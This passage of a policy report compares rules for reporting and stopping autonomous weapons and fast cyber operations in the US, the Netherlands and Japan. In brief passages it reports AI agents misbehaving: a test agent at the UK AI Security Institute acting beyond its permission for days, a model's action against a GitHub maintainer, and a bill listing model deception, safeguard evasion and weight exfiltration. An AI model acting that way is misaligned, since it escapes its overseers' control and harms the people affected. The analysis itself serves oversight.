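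A replay also mainly provides evidence about the model that acted, and developers replace models quickly. By the time AISI published its replays of Mythos 5, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. On 28 September, AISI had reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

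## Reporting duties for autonomous weapons and military AI

AISI published a first account of its agent's attack within a week, although its report cited no law that required one. The Pentagon, by contrast, is legally required to tell Congress which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and when it has waived its own review of one. These requirements cover the weapons themselves rather than each use of them. Other laws may bring a particular strike to Congress's attention, but none of these reporting duties arises because a machine chose the target. Several bills introduced in June 2026 would go further, but none had become law by early December.

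### The Pentagon's own review

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, is the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon, such as a homing missile fired at a particular ship, engages only targets that an operator has selected.

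The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It does not require a person to approve each shot.

The firmer control is a senior review. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer, must approve an autonomous weapon before its formal development begins. A similar group reviews the weapon again before the military issues it to units. This group looks at the test results, the legal review, and whether the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander sets. Their approval covers a type of weapon, and once they give it, units have standing authority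 to let the weapon choose targets within those limits.

The main exemption from the senior review is for supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that arrive too fast or in too great a number for operators to handle. These weapons may select objects but not people as targets, though the objects can include crewed aircraft. Patriot batteries in automatic mode shot down friendly jets in 2003, and such batteries seem to fit the exemption.

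The speed of an attack is a good reason for letting a defensive system fire without asking permission, but a weaker reason for skipping a review that takes place long before any attack. A better reason for skipping it is that the military has used such systems for decades and knows them well, though the Patriot's record suggests that long use doesn't always reveal their faults.

If the need is urgent, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons.

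### What Congress hears under current law

Section 1066 of the 2025 defense act requires periodic reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A year later, Congress added legal reviews to the topics the reports must cover.

Section 1061 of the 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, added a requirement that the Secretary of Defense notify the congressional defense committees in writing within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon or technology, and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

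Each report therefore covers one waiver. Suppose the Deputy Secretary waives review of a new attack drone on 1 March and units start using it the next day. The committees need not hear of it until 31 March, and by then the drones may have selected thousands of targets. The cyber notice, by contrast, is due within 48 hours and covers an operation. The waiver notice need not include the number of drones, where units will use them or what the drones have already hit. If a drone kills the wrong people in April, section 1061 does not require a second notice.

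The exemptions create a larger gap. An exempt weapon needs no waiver, so it produces no waiver notice. The fastest defensive weapons, which leave people the least time to intervene, can therefore reach the field without a senior review or a notice under section 1061.

Both controls also rest on a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite. Section 1061 covers "any successor directive", but if a new directive dropped the senior review, there would be no review to waive. Congress would at least find out, because a 2023 law requires the Secretary to report changes to the directive within 30 days. Congress could then put the review into statute, as some members already want. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon, which may be one reason these members no longer want to rely on a directive.

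The other AI provisions in the 2026 act that are closest to this subject concern what the Pentagon builds and buys. A new team must write department-wide standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### The HALO Act

U.S. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June. It would apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets.

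The Secretary would have to name a commander accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much the AI contributed, so no one could blame the software alone. But the bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer with command over the system, who will often be far from the console. One "class of engagements" might also include every shot a weapon fires in a year. It is hard to see how that officer could exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over each shot, as the bill also requires. The rule might still be useful, because an officer who must answer for a year of shots has a reason to set narrow limits at the start.

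Those limits are the part of the bill best suited to governing machine-speed action. Designers would have to build each weapon to finish an engagement within a set time, area and group of targets, and to break off if it cannot. The weapon could resume only after an operator and the commander had evaluated the problem. An armed drone that lost contact with its operators could not pick new targets. Software can apply such limits as fast as the weapon fires, but a limit on targets does not help if the software mistakes a jet for a missile it is allowed to shoot.

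The bill would also require each weapon to record its targeting data, its decision logic and its operators' actions in enough detail for a later review of compliance. Such records would have helped investigators of the Patriot shootdowns. To rerun an engagement with one fact changed, as AISI did with Mythos 5, investigators would also need the exact version of the software that acted, and the bill does not expressly require the Pentagon to keep that version.

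Every six months, two reports would go to the armed services, intelligence and judiciary committees of both chambers. In one, the Secretary would describe "significant operational use" of AI over the previous year and give a detailed account of critical incidents, such as those that killed or injured civilians. Because this report would be due every six months but cover a full year, an incident that staff recorded too late for one report could still appear in the next. The FBI's reports on national security letters had no such overlap and omitted thousands of requests.

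The other half-yearly report would list every weapon in the field that the Secretary could not certify as compliant, with a justification for keeping it there and a plan to fix or retire it. The bill is inconsistent here, because the Secretary would have to "immediately cease all use" of any weapon already in use that failed its review, yet the plan for that weapon may include a justification for continuing to use it.

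Schiff's bill would also create a central repository for operational incidents, weapon failures and unintended behaviour. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees realistic testing of weapons, would run it. The bill would not give Congress a right of access to the repository.

The bill's exceptions are more carefully designed than the directive's, with one flaw. Systems used only against incoming munitions would be exempt from the design rules and senior review when there is no time to authorise each shot and nobody could reasonably foresee death or serious injury. Cyber capabilities would be exempt from the same rules. Both would still be subject to the testing and reporting sections, so Congress could still receive an account of an accident.

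This division is sensible because it relaxes control beforehand where time is short and keeps the duty to explain afterwards. Its flaw is that the record-keeping rule is one of the design rules, so an exempt weapon would not have to keep the decision records its accident report would depend on. The testing section requires the Pentagon to collect system data after fielding, which might be enough if the standards were demanding. Moving the record-keeping rule into that section would be simpler.

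### S. 4656 and concerning model behaviour

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, six days before Schiff introduced his bill. Its duty to report incidents falls first on the companies that supply the Pentagon with *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose AI models that the Secretary designates as important to national security.

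A supplier would have 72 hours from discovery to report security breaches such as the theft of a model or tampering with its training data. These breaches include attempts by the model itself to copy its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, out of the company's systems. The supplier would have seven days to report "materially concerning model behavior" that it had not already disclosed. The bill's examples include deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action". The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the two Armed Services committees, so Congress could learn of the behaviour within 14 days of the company's discovery.

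The deadline runs from discovery, whereas the cyber notice's deadline runs from the event. The duty also covers the model's behaviour wherever it occurs. If a covered supplier found that its model had done what Mythos 5 did to the GitHub maintainer in July, the supplier would very probably have to tell the Pentagon, even though the test was civilian.

However, a report under this duty need not describe a military engagement. A targeting model that misidentifies a truck while acting within its permission has taken no unauthorised action. The Secretary could still classify the mistake as a reportable incident, or a supplier might judge that it poses a significant risk, but the bill does not clearly require either conclusion.

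Gillibrand's bill relies more on control before deployment. An official at under secretary level or above would have to approve each high-risk use of AI, and the Secretary would have to notify the Armed Services committees 15 days before the first deployment in each category. In extraordinary circumstances, the notice could come within 48 hours after deployment. The categories include AI that supports cyber operations with effects outside the Pentagon's own systems, a use that Directive 3000.09 does not cover. But later deployments in the same category would not require notice.

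The bill would ban autonomous weapons with a few exceptions, mostly for supervised local defense like that in the directive. The Secretary would have to send the defense committees a certification 30 days before fielding an excepted weapon. The Pentagon could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its missions. That permission would expire after three years, and renewal would require the Secretary to certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits.

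None of the duties already in force combines congressional approval with an expiry date in this way. The certification at renewal is the weak point because it would come from the department that wants to keep the weapon, much as the surveillance court relied on the NSA's own reports when granting renewals.

### One accident under each set of rules

An example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an AI-controlled gun, supervised by an operator, is defending a US base abroad against drones. It mistakes a civilian rescue helicopter for a drone and shoots it down. The results below are interpretations of the text, except those for the Senate committee's bill, which are based on published summaries.

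| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What Congress would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1061 | Law | Nothing, because the gun was exempt and needed no waiver |
| Section 1066 | Law | At most, that the military had approved or deployed the gun |
| HALO Act | Introduced and sent to committee in June | An account of the deaths in a half-yearly report, if the Secretary counted the gun's use as significant |
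| S. 4656 | Introduced and sent to committee in June | A certification 30 days before fielding, and notice of the shootdown only if it counted as a covered incident |
| Senate committee's 2027 defense bill | Final text under negotiation | Uncertain, although the Pentagon would have to log the shootdown |

### The 2027 defense bill

The proposals with the best chance of becoming law are in the annual defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, two days after Schiff introduced the HALO Act. That version mostly followed a different bill, from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted the language. The Arms Control Association reports that the committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly wanted to ensure that people keep authority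 over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026).

The committee's text would put the directive's review into law, so a Secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new policy. Weapons would have to let operators intervene or shut them down, and would have to keep records of the data and logic used to select targets. The Senate Armed Services Committee also lists a "centralized incident reporting repository" in its summary of the bill.

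This repository would include near misses as well as failures and unintended behaviour. Near misses may be the most valuable entries, and the HALO Act's version does not mention them. The false tracks that Patriot units did not report to each other before the 2003 shootdowns would have belonged in this repository. The committee's summary gives no deadline for passing entries to Congress, so the repository looks more like a tool for the Pentagon's own engineers than a duty to notify an overseer.

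The House bill includes its own AI incident reporting programme and an update to the Pentagon's autonomy policy. The House passed it on 22 July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*), a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version. Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran, so a dispute about the war also held up the AI provisions. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026) were still comparing the House bill with the Senate committee's draft in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*.

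On 4 December, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that negotiators could release the final text of the defense bill within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so some version will probably become law, but the incident provisions could still be changed or removed.

### Burden, secrecy and delay

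Military objections to duties like these usually concern paperwork, secrecy and slower fielding. Congress has yielded to the paperwork objection before, when it let the Pentagon combine its legal reviews of cyber weapons into one quarterly report. The 2026 bills would not require a notice for every engagement. Schiff's would limit after-action reports to significant uses of AI, and Gillibrand's would tie its advance notice to a system's category. These limits reduce the number of reports, but they let the Secretary decide which uses are significant or which category a system belongs to. Producing the records should take little effort, since the software can write them as it runs, and most of the work is in having people read them.

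Secrecy is a fair concern where a report would expose a weapon's faults. The HALO Act's list of fielded weapons that fail its requirements would be valuable to an adversary, and the bill does not specify whether the list would be classified. Gillibrand's bill handles this better by requiring procedures to protect classified information, trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities. A classified annex, as in section 1061, would also work. The need for secrecy does not justify withholding the information from committees that already handle secret material.

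The complaint about delay applies most strongly to Gillibrand's joint resolutions. S. 4656 includes a fast procedure, under which a committee would lose control of a resolution after 20 days and Senate debate could last no more than ten hours. But the vote could still fail, and a weapon could not be fielded without a resolution. The complaint hardly applies to incident reports, which nobody has to finish before firing. It applies partly to records and shutdown controls, because engineers would have to build and test them before fielding.

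Supporters reply that the safeguards serve the military too. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to write them into the 2027 act to protect safety, ethics and the Pentagon's legal obligations. The Senate committee evidently saw no conflict between reporting and speed, since its bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology and directs it to deploy AI agents across the department "at scale and speed".

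Staffing may be a more serious problem than any of these objections. Both the HALO Act and the Senate committee's text rely on the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to check that autonomous weapons work as intended, and Schiff would have the same office run the repository. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

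## Dutch, Japanese and US cyber programmes that mix prior approval with later review

Senator Gillibrand's bill, which has not become law, would require approval before a weapon is fielded and a new decision three years later. Since 2024, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States have each created a cyber programme that combines prior approval with later review. The Dutch law gives a supervisor binding powers while an operation is running. In Japan, an independent commission must approve each operation unless there is no time to ask. The US programme lets private companies break into foreign criminals' systems, but they need written approval for each operation and must stop if they exceed it.

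### Dutch supervision during an operation

Under a 2017 law, a minister gives the Dutch civilian and military intelligence services, the AIVD and the MIVD, permission to use intrusive methods such as hacking. An approval board, the TIB, reviews many of these permissions in advance to check whether they are lawful. A separate supervisor, the CTIVD, examines what the services do with them.

This arrangement is awkward when a state's hackers switch to a new server, because the services may need another permission before they can follow. The services complained that the 2017 law held them back and argued that they needed to act faster, as the TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament.

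A temporary law, in force since 1 July 2024, applies when the Dutch intelligence services investigate countries that run offensive cyber programmes against Dutch interests, mainly Russia and China. The interior and defence ministers reviewed the law in a letter to parliament (Ministers van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties en van Defensie, 2025). They explain that it replaced parts of the approval board's advance check with binding supervision by the CTIVD. For example, the services can add an identifier, such as a new server, to an operation already under way without submitting a new request, and the CTIVD can review the addition while the operation continues.

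If the supervisor finds that the services are using one of these powers unlawfully, its finding is binding and the services must stop. US inspectors general do not have the power to make an agency stop.

The law moved some controls to a later stage, but after rulings by the EU's Court of Justice it also required the approval board to check the real-time interception of traffic and location data in advance. These data show who is in contact with whom and where they are. The law also gave the supervisor a binding say over whether the services can keep using a bulk dataset past its original end date. Both rules apply to all the services' investigations, including those unrelated to hostile states.

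Because the two bodies can bind the government, the law lets the government appeal their decisions directly to the country's highest administrative court, part of the Council of State. By December 2025 there had been one appeal, which the Minister of Defence brought against the approval board. During the case the court asked the supervisor for written information. The board questioned whether the law allowed this, and the court ruled that it did.

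A Dutch minister who disagrees with the supervisory body has to persuade a court, whereas the FBI, in its dispute with the inspector general over telephone records, needed only the agreement of the Justice Department's own lawyers.

### A late start and a thin evaluation

When the law took effect, problems with its premises and capacity kept the supervisor from fully overseeing the services under the new rules. The approval board would assess requests under the law only if the supervisor could oversee the operations that followed, so the law did not fully apply until 1 October 2025. Even then, one form of automated analysis was excluded. Although the services had asked for the law because they needed speed, 15 months of its four-year term had passed by that date.

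The approval board was right to insist, because it was giving up part of its own check on the understanding that someone else would check later. For more than a year, nobody could do that later check properly. Congress was less careful with Section 702 surveillance, which could continue after the duty to audit FBI searches had ended.

The delay left little to evaluate. Under the parts of the law that could be used from the start, the services had submitted a few dozen requests to the approval board and datasets to the supervisor. They had tried the new rule on adding identifiers in three pilot requests, and a new way of describing the risks of a hack in one. Based on interviews inside the services, the ministers reported that adding identifiers had made operations more effective. Three requests are weak evidence for that, especially because the people interviewed had wanted the power.

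The supervisor had made no binding finding of unlawfulness about the powers that the services had rarely or never used. Instead, it had discussed a limited number of cases with them. There were too few operations to tell whether the services stayed within the law or gave way in these discussions because they knew a binding finding could follow.

The ministers concluded that it was too early to judge whether the law had increased speed while keeping adequate safeguards. In its own letter to parliament, the CTIVD brought up the effectiveness of binding supervision in general and the sharing of data with foreign partners. The ministers thought it was too early to draw conclusions about those issues too.

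Prior approval could still be slow. In a few cases the board took more than four weeks to decide, and it acknowledged that a limited number of operations had waited longer than usual. The ministers want the next law to set a deadline for the board's decisions.

### Two disputes about data in bulk

The temporary law has a provision on automated analysis of data that the services intercept in bulk from cables. The approval board and the supervisor disagreed with the services about how to apply it, and by December 2025 the services had done no such analysis under the law. Senators later asked how to resolve the disagreement quickly, and the ministers replied in *Beantwoording vragen invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet* (2026).

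The NSA did the opposite with its alert list, which it ran on its own reading of the court's order. The Dutch services lost the use of a tool they wanted, which might have found real threats, but their overseers did not have to discover the practice years later.

The other dispute concerns an older safeguard, which the temporary law has begun to loosen. After an advisory referendum on the 2017 law, the government promised to filter out traffic from popular streaming and download services, such as Netflix and BitTorrent, before intelligence staff could examine it. The temporary law dropped that promise for investigations of hostile states, because hackers can use these services too. But applying this exception would have required two separate collection systems, which the intelligence services found unworkable, so they kept filtering out the traffic in all investigations.

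In response, the ministers planned to drop the filter for all investigations, including those outside the temporary law. The services would still destroy irrelevant data, but later. The ministers promised not to begin before parliament had debated the change. Even so, they were about to extend the measure to all investigations before anyone had properly evaluated it, though parliament had accepted it only for a limited class of investigations and a limited period.

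The temporary law lapses automatically after four years, on 1 July 2028. The government is revising the 2017 law and plans to use the lessons from the temporary one. If the new law is late, the services can still hack and intercept under the 2017 rules, which require fuller advance checks. Missing the Dutch deadline would therefore be less disruptive than letting Section 702 lapse. But the advance check on location data would apparently lapse with the temporary law, unless the new law keeps it.

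### Japanese approval, and the exception for urgent cases

Japan's parliament passed two cyber defence acts on 16 May 2025 that let the police and the Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military) enter and disable a computer that attackers are using. Slides from the cabinet's cyber office describe the steps (内閣官房国家サイバー統括室, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について*, 2025). Officers log in remotely, perhaps through the same weakness the attacker used, and look for the attack software. They then stop or delete it, or change the settings to lock the attacker out.

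Attackers work through chains of hijacked machines, such as household routers, so the computer an officer disables usually belongs to someone else, who may also be a victim. Most of these machines are also abroad. The police traced more than 99 percent of the attack traffic they observed in 2024 to foreign addresses.

In Japan, several people must agree before an operation against a computer abroad. The National Security Council, a group of senior ministers under the Prime Minister, adopted rules for such operations in December 2025 (国家安全保障会議, *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*, 2025). The council first discusses a policy for responding to the series of attacks in question. The cabinet's cyber office then divides the work between the police and the military, and the foreign minister checks whether international law permits the operation. Japan might justify an operation, for instance, by arguing that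 it had no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger.

An independent body, the Cyber Communications Information Supervisory Commission, gives the final approval. The Prime Minister appoints its chair and four members with the consent of both chambers. The commission approves an operation if the request meets the law's conditions, mainly that serious harm to people or property could follow without urgent action. US military cyber operations need no comparable approval from outside the executive branch.

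Officers can act without the commission's prior approval if there is no time to ask for it. The bill that created this power, 内閣官房's *重要電子計算機に対する不正な行為による被害の防止に関する法律の施行に伴う関係法律の整備等に関する法律*, gives the example of an attack already under way that could seriously disrupt an important computer. The officers must then notify the commission "promptly", with no fixed deadline in hours. The commission checks whether the operation met the law's conditions, including whether there was no time to ask. If necessary, it sends recommended changes to the head of the police force concerned or to the defence minister.

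The commission can refuse an operation that can wait for its decision, but it can only make recommendations about one that was too urgent to wait. Fast attacks are the most likely to qualify for this emergency exception. If they become normal, the exception could cover most operations, and the commission would mainly write recommendations. It would keep some leverage, because officers would need its approval to continue an operation after the emergency had passed.

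Japan's emergency exception removes the need for the independent commission's approval, but officers must still consult the foreign minister before acting on a computer abroad. They must also act under the direction of the police chief or the defence minister. Officials are supposed to coordinate in advance so that operations can move quickly, but the law does not seem to allow software to choose a foreign server and enter it before any minister has been told.

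### Who learns of a Japanese operation

After an operation, officers must tell the computer's administrator without delay, unless this would interfere with preventing harm or they cannot find the administrator. No American notice duty for cyber operations requires telling the machine's owner. An owner is well placed to report damage that the officers missed, so this notice could be useful even if no committee reads it.

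The ministers in charge of the police and the military also report operations to the National Security Council "in a timely manner". The American deadline for reporting covert action is similarly vague, but here the council has already discussed the policy behind the operation.

The commission reports to the Diet and publishes a summary. The lower house amended the bill to require separate counts for the police and the military of the requests for approval, the approvals, the notices of urgent operations and the recommendations that followed. The report must also outline the recommendations.

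These counts of approvals and after-the-fact notices will show how often officers skip prior approval. If there were 5 notices and 50 approvals one year, and 50 notices and 5 approvals the next, the Diet would know that officers had begun to skip prior approval in most cases. But the figures need not show how many computers each operation affected, and a single notice could cover a whole network of hijacked routers.

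Japan's military also needs an order from the Prime Minister before it can help defend civilian systems. The order must specify the attack, the computers to protect, the measures and the period, and the Prime Minister must end the operation early if it is no longer needed. Troops who guard the military's own computers, or those of US forces in Japan, do not need this order, but the requirement for the commission's approval and the rules on urgent cases still apply to them.

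### The Japanese law in operation

In March 2026 Japan's cabinet set the start date for the powers to enter and disable servers, according to Jiji Press's *Japan to Begin Active Cyber Defense Operations in Oct*, and they took effect on 1 October. The government plans to begin collecting communications data by autumn 2027, according to テレ朝NEWS's television report *「能動的サイバー防御」きょう開始 警察や自衛隊 攻撃サーバー侵入し無害化措置* (2026), which also mentions concern that the collection could breach the constitution's guarantee of secret communications.

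In December 2026 the police and the military can act, but they do not yet have the data that was meant to help them find attacking servers. The government does not announce individual operations, as the software engineer Jxck (2026) explains in *「能動的サイバー防御」と「サイバー対処能力強化法」は何であって・何でないか*. The commission's report to the Diet will probably be the first systematic account of how the powers work in practice.

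Data collection will be heavily automated, with software picking out technical information, such as internet addresses and commands, and immediately deleting the rest before any person sees it. The commission must approve collection that the users of the communications have not agreed to, and officials set the selection criteria when they seek that approval. The commission then inspects how agencies handle the data and can demand disciplinary action. This suits fast software better than approving each action, because the commission can examine the criteria once and then check whether the software follows them. The court that oversaw the NSA's alert list learned too late that this check is essential.

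In a Keio University working paper, Ichida (2026) considers the Japanese acts almost equivalent to American and British practice, but with many challenges remaining. Some politicians already think the acts are too slow. On 27 October, less than four weeks after operations began, the opposition leader Yuichiro Tamaki said the system might already be obsolete. He pointed to an attack on the internet company GMO and argued that attackers can use AI without restrictions while defenders cannot (日本時事新聞, *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」*, 2026). Tamaki wants new legislation, which he calls "Active Cyber Defense 2.0".

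Tamaki may be right about the gap in speed, but outsiders can learn very little from four weeks of secret operations about whether prior approval is slowing the defenders down. The Diet chose a scheduled review over an expiry date. About three years after the data-collection rules take effect, the government must examine how those rules and the duty to report attacks have worked. The review clause does not specifically mention the power to disable servers.

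### American companies under written approval

On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026), that creates a programme in which private US companies spy on foreign cyber criminals and disrupt or destroy their systems on the government's behalf. Two executive directors run the programme, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security.

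A company first has to pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the departments. It may make commercial agreements with public agencies and with private businesses, which pass on information about threats. It uses this information to propose an operation. The directors must review every proposal, or "package", consult each other and give written approval and direction before the company acts. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or would amount to a use of force under international law. If an operation targets an American, the Justice Department must make sure any necessary court order is in place first.

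Officials outside the company make the decision, so for the company this is prior approval. Within the government, it looks more like the FBI's old arrangement for national security letters, in which only FBI employees approved the FBI's requests. The directors also depend on companies for much of their information, and a company whose business is disrupting criminals has an incentive to find more of them.

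The definition of a permitted target adds to the risk. The programme may target only groups that are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction, but the directors must assume that a group qualifies unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A company could therefore attack what looked like an ordinary ransomware gang and find out later that it had attacked a foreign intelligence service.

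### The duty to cease and notify

The memorandum's most useful rule covers operations that exceed their approved limits. A company that discovers it has exceeded them must stop the operation, follow procedures to limit the use of any information it should not have, and immediately notify the programme's coordination centre, which then notifies the Justice Department. The examples are all domestic, such as hitting an American's computer by mistake, but the duty applies to any breach of the limits.

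Under the memorandum, the people running the operation must first halt it themselves, which they can do faster than an outside overseer could read a message and decide what to do. The 48-hour notice for military cyber operations, by contrast, does not oblige anyone to halt.

The duty to stop is weak because it depends on what a company "discovers". A company that does not check its software's actions closely will discover less, and may look more compliant than a careful competitor. Such a duty would not have helped in the days before the UK AI Security Institute noticed what its agents were doing.

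Oddly, a company that comes to believe an approved operation might kill someone must notify the centre immediately, but the notification clause does not require it to stop. The duty to cease might still apply, because the directors cannot have approved a likely death. It would be better if the operating procedures explicitly required the company to stop.

### Bonds, renewals and the missing report to Congress

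The memorandum allows the two departments to require at least $1 million from each company, as a bond or in escrow. The company forfeits the money if it breaks its contract. A large technology company could easily afford the minimum, but that amount might keep out some of the small specialist firms that the memorandum is meant to include.

A bond could also make companies less honest, because a firm that reports its own mistake may give the government the evidence it needs to take the money. FBI staff rarely reported their own possible violations involving national security letters, even though they had no bond to lose. The procedures could reduce this problem by letting a company keep its bond if it stops and reports quickly, and taking the whole bond if it hides a breach.

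Programme officials must also evaluate every company at least once a year before it can continue in the programme. The evaluation covers the company's general conduct and works much like a short-term licence. It could be a stronger incentive than the bond for a company that expects years of government work. Its value depends on what officials can see, and the memorandum leaves the companies' reporting requirements to the operating procedures.

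The directors must complete a report on the programme within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, and then every year. It goes to the homeland security adviser and the National Cyber Director, both White House officials. The public text does not require any report to Congress. The 48-hour notice to the defense committees does not make up for this, because it covers only operations by the armed forces.

Congress can still call witnesses, and the two departments' inspectors general can investigate if they get access to the records. Foreign owners of damaged computers have less recourse, because the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue over a breach of its rules.

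*The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the memorandum lacked details that would "make or break the effort". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected the operating procedures to clarify how the programme would work. These procedures were due within 60 days, by 11 October. The directors cannot approve an operation that does not comply with them, so the programme cannot lawfully start until they are issued.

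The memorandum does not require the government to publish the procedures, so the public might not learn of a missed deadline. A classified annex governs the sequence of steps in an operation and the test for deciding that a target is a criminal group, so outsiders may not learn how officials choose targets even if the government publishes some of the procedures.

### Who can stop an operation

| | Netherlands | Japan | United States |
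|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves beforehand | A minister, with the approval board checking many permissions | The independent commission, after consultation with the foreign minister for computers abroad | Two executive directors, in writing |
| What can happen before anyone outside approves it | Adding identifiers to a running operation | An urgent operation, with prompt notice to the commission | Nothing |
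| Who reviews later | The supervisor, also during the operation | The commission | The directors, the Justice Department and White House officials |
| Whether that reviewer can stop it | Yes, with a binding finding that the government can appeal | Only by refusing approval for further action | The directors can presumably withdraw approval |
| Expiry date | 1 July 2028 | None, but part of the law has a scheduled review | None in the public text |

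The American column looks strictest in its second row, but how strict it is depends largely on what one package covers. Suppose a company's software follows a gang through hijacked computers and disables 300 of them in an hour. If the package lists particular computers, the software exceeds its limits at the first unlisted one, but if it covers "servers the gang is using", one written approval may cover all 300. The memorandum requires the directors to create standard templates for packages, which will determine how much one signature can cover.

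In Japan, officers using the same software would have to consult the foreign minister, even in an emergency. The Dutch services collect intelligence under their temporary law and are not tasked with disabling criminals' servers, as this programme is, but they could use similar software to follow a hostile state's hackers. Their supervisor could then stop the operation partway through if someone there was watching during that hour.

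## What decides whether later review changes machine-speed action

The cases differ in what counted as a single reportable item under each duty, how long outsiders took to find out, and whether they could stop what they found.

| Case | Reporting unit | Delay before someone outside the operation knew | Could that outsider stop it? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive US cyber operations | An operation | Up to 48 hours, by law | No | No operation that is publicly known |
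| Arms sales to Iran, 1986 | The whole initiative | 290 days | No | Sales ended 16 days after exposure |
| Iran war, 2026 | Each outbreak of hostilities | None | In law after 60 days, but not in practice | Officials' explanations, while the war went on |
| FBI exigent letters | A request made by national security letter | About 3 years | No | The FBI banned them after 4 years |
| FBI searches of Section 702 data | A search term | Unclear | Yes, the court | Fewer recorded searches and better compliance |
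| NSA alert list | The programme, about every 90 days | 32 months | Yes, the court | The NSA switched it off within 15 days |
| Patriot shootdowns | A shootdown | Almost none | Yes, the Air Force | Batteries lost their authority to fire alone |
| AISI's test agent | An incident, covering 19 actions | Up to 3 days | Yes, AISI's staff | AISI ended every run within an hour |
| Waivers for autonomous weapons | A waiver | Up to 30 days, by law | No | Nothing known yet |
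| Dutch hacking operations | An operation, while it runs | None, if the supervisor is watching | Yes | No binding finding by December 2025 |
| Urgent Japanese cyber operations | An operation | "Promptly", with no fixed limit | Only by refusing further approval | No public results yet |
| US companies' cyber programme | A breach that the company discovers | Immediate notice after discovery | Presumably, by withdrawing approval | Nothing known yet |

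Problems ended fastest where the people who found out could also stop them, as at AISI. But overseers also need an accurate account of what they oversee. The surveillance court had full power over the NSA's programme but did not use it for 32 months, because the agency had given it a false description.

The arms sales and the exigent letters do not fit this pattern. The Lebanese magazine and the inspector general that exposed them could not give orders, yet both practices ended within weeks. Officials could not defend either one in public. The Iran war is the opposite exception. It was public, the law set a deadline and both chambers voted to end it, but the President was willing to defend it openly and continued it.

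Problems usually took much longer to discover than to begin correcting. The NSA needed 15 days to switch off a list that had run for 32 months, and AISI needed an hour to end runs in which agents had been misbehaving for up to three days. A shorter deadline for notices would have made little difference in either case, because nobody who could have sent one knew there was anything to report. The Patriot inquiries are the main exception, since everyone knew about the shootdowns immediately but the findings took more than a year.

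The practices that went unreported were often the fastest ones. The FBI did not count requests written on post-it notes or uses of its filter, the NSA did not treat its daily matching as a search, and Patriot units did not tell each other about false tracks.

The sample is a dozen cases, and most of the older ones became public because something went badly wrong. It would not include a case in which a classified notice led a committee to persuade the Pentagon to drop a bad plan.

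### The arithmetic of delay

The expected number of faulty actions before a correction is a simple product:

faulty actions = actions per second × share that are faulty × seconds until someone changes the rule

Suppose defensive software acts once a second and gets one action in 10,000 wrong. In 48 hours it acts 172,800 times, so it makes about 17 mistakes.

| Time until the rule changes | Expected faulty actions |
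|---|---|
| 1 hour (AISI's response after its alert) | 0.4 |
| 48 hours (the cyber notice deadline) | 17 |
| 90 days (roughly one renewal period for the NSA's programme) | 780 |
| 32 months (how long the NSA's alert list went unnoticed) | 8,400 |

The figure of 17 understates the mistakes expected under the 48-hour notice. The notice only starts the process of changing the rule, and mistakes continue until somebody changes it. If the committee and the Pentagon take another 12 days to agree on a change, the expected total is about 120.

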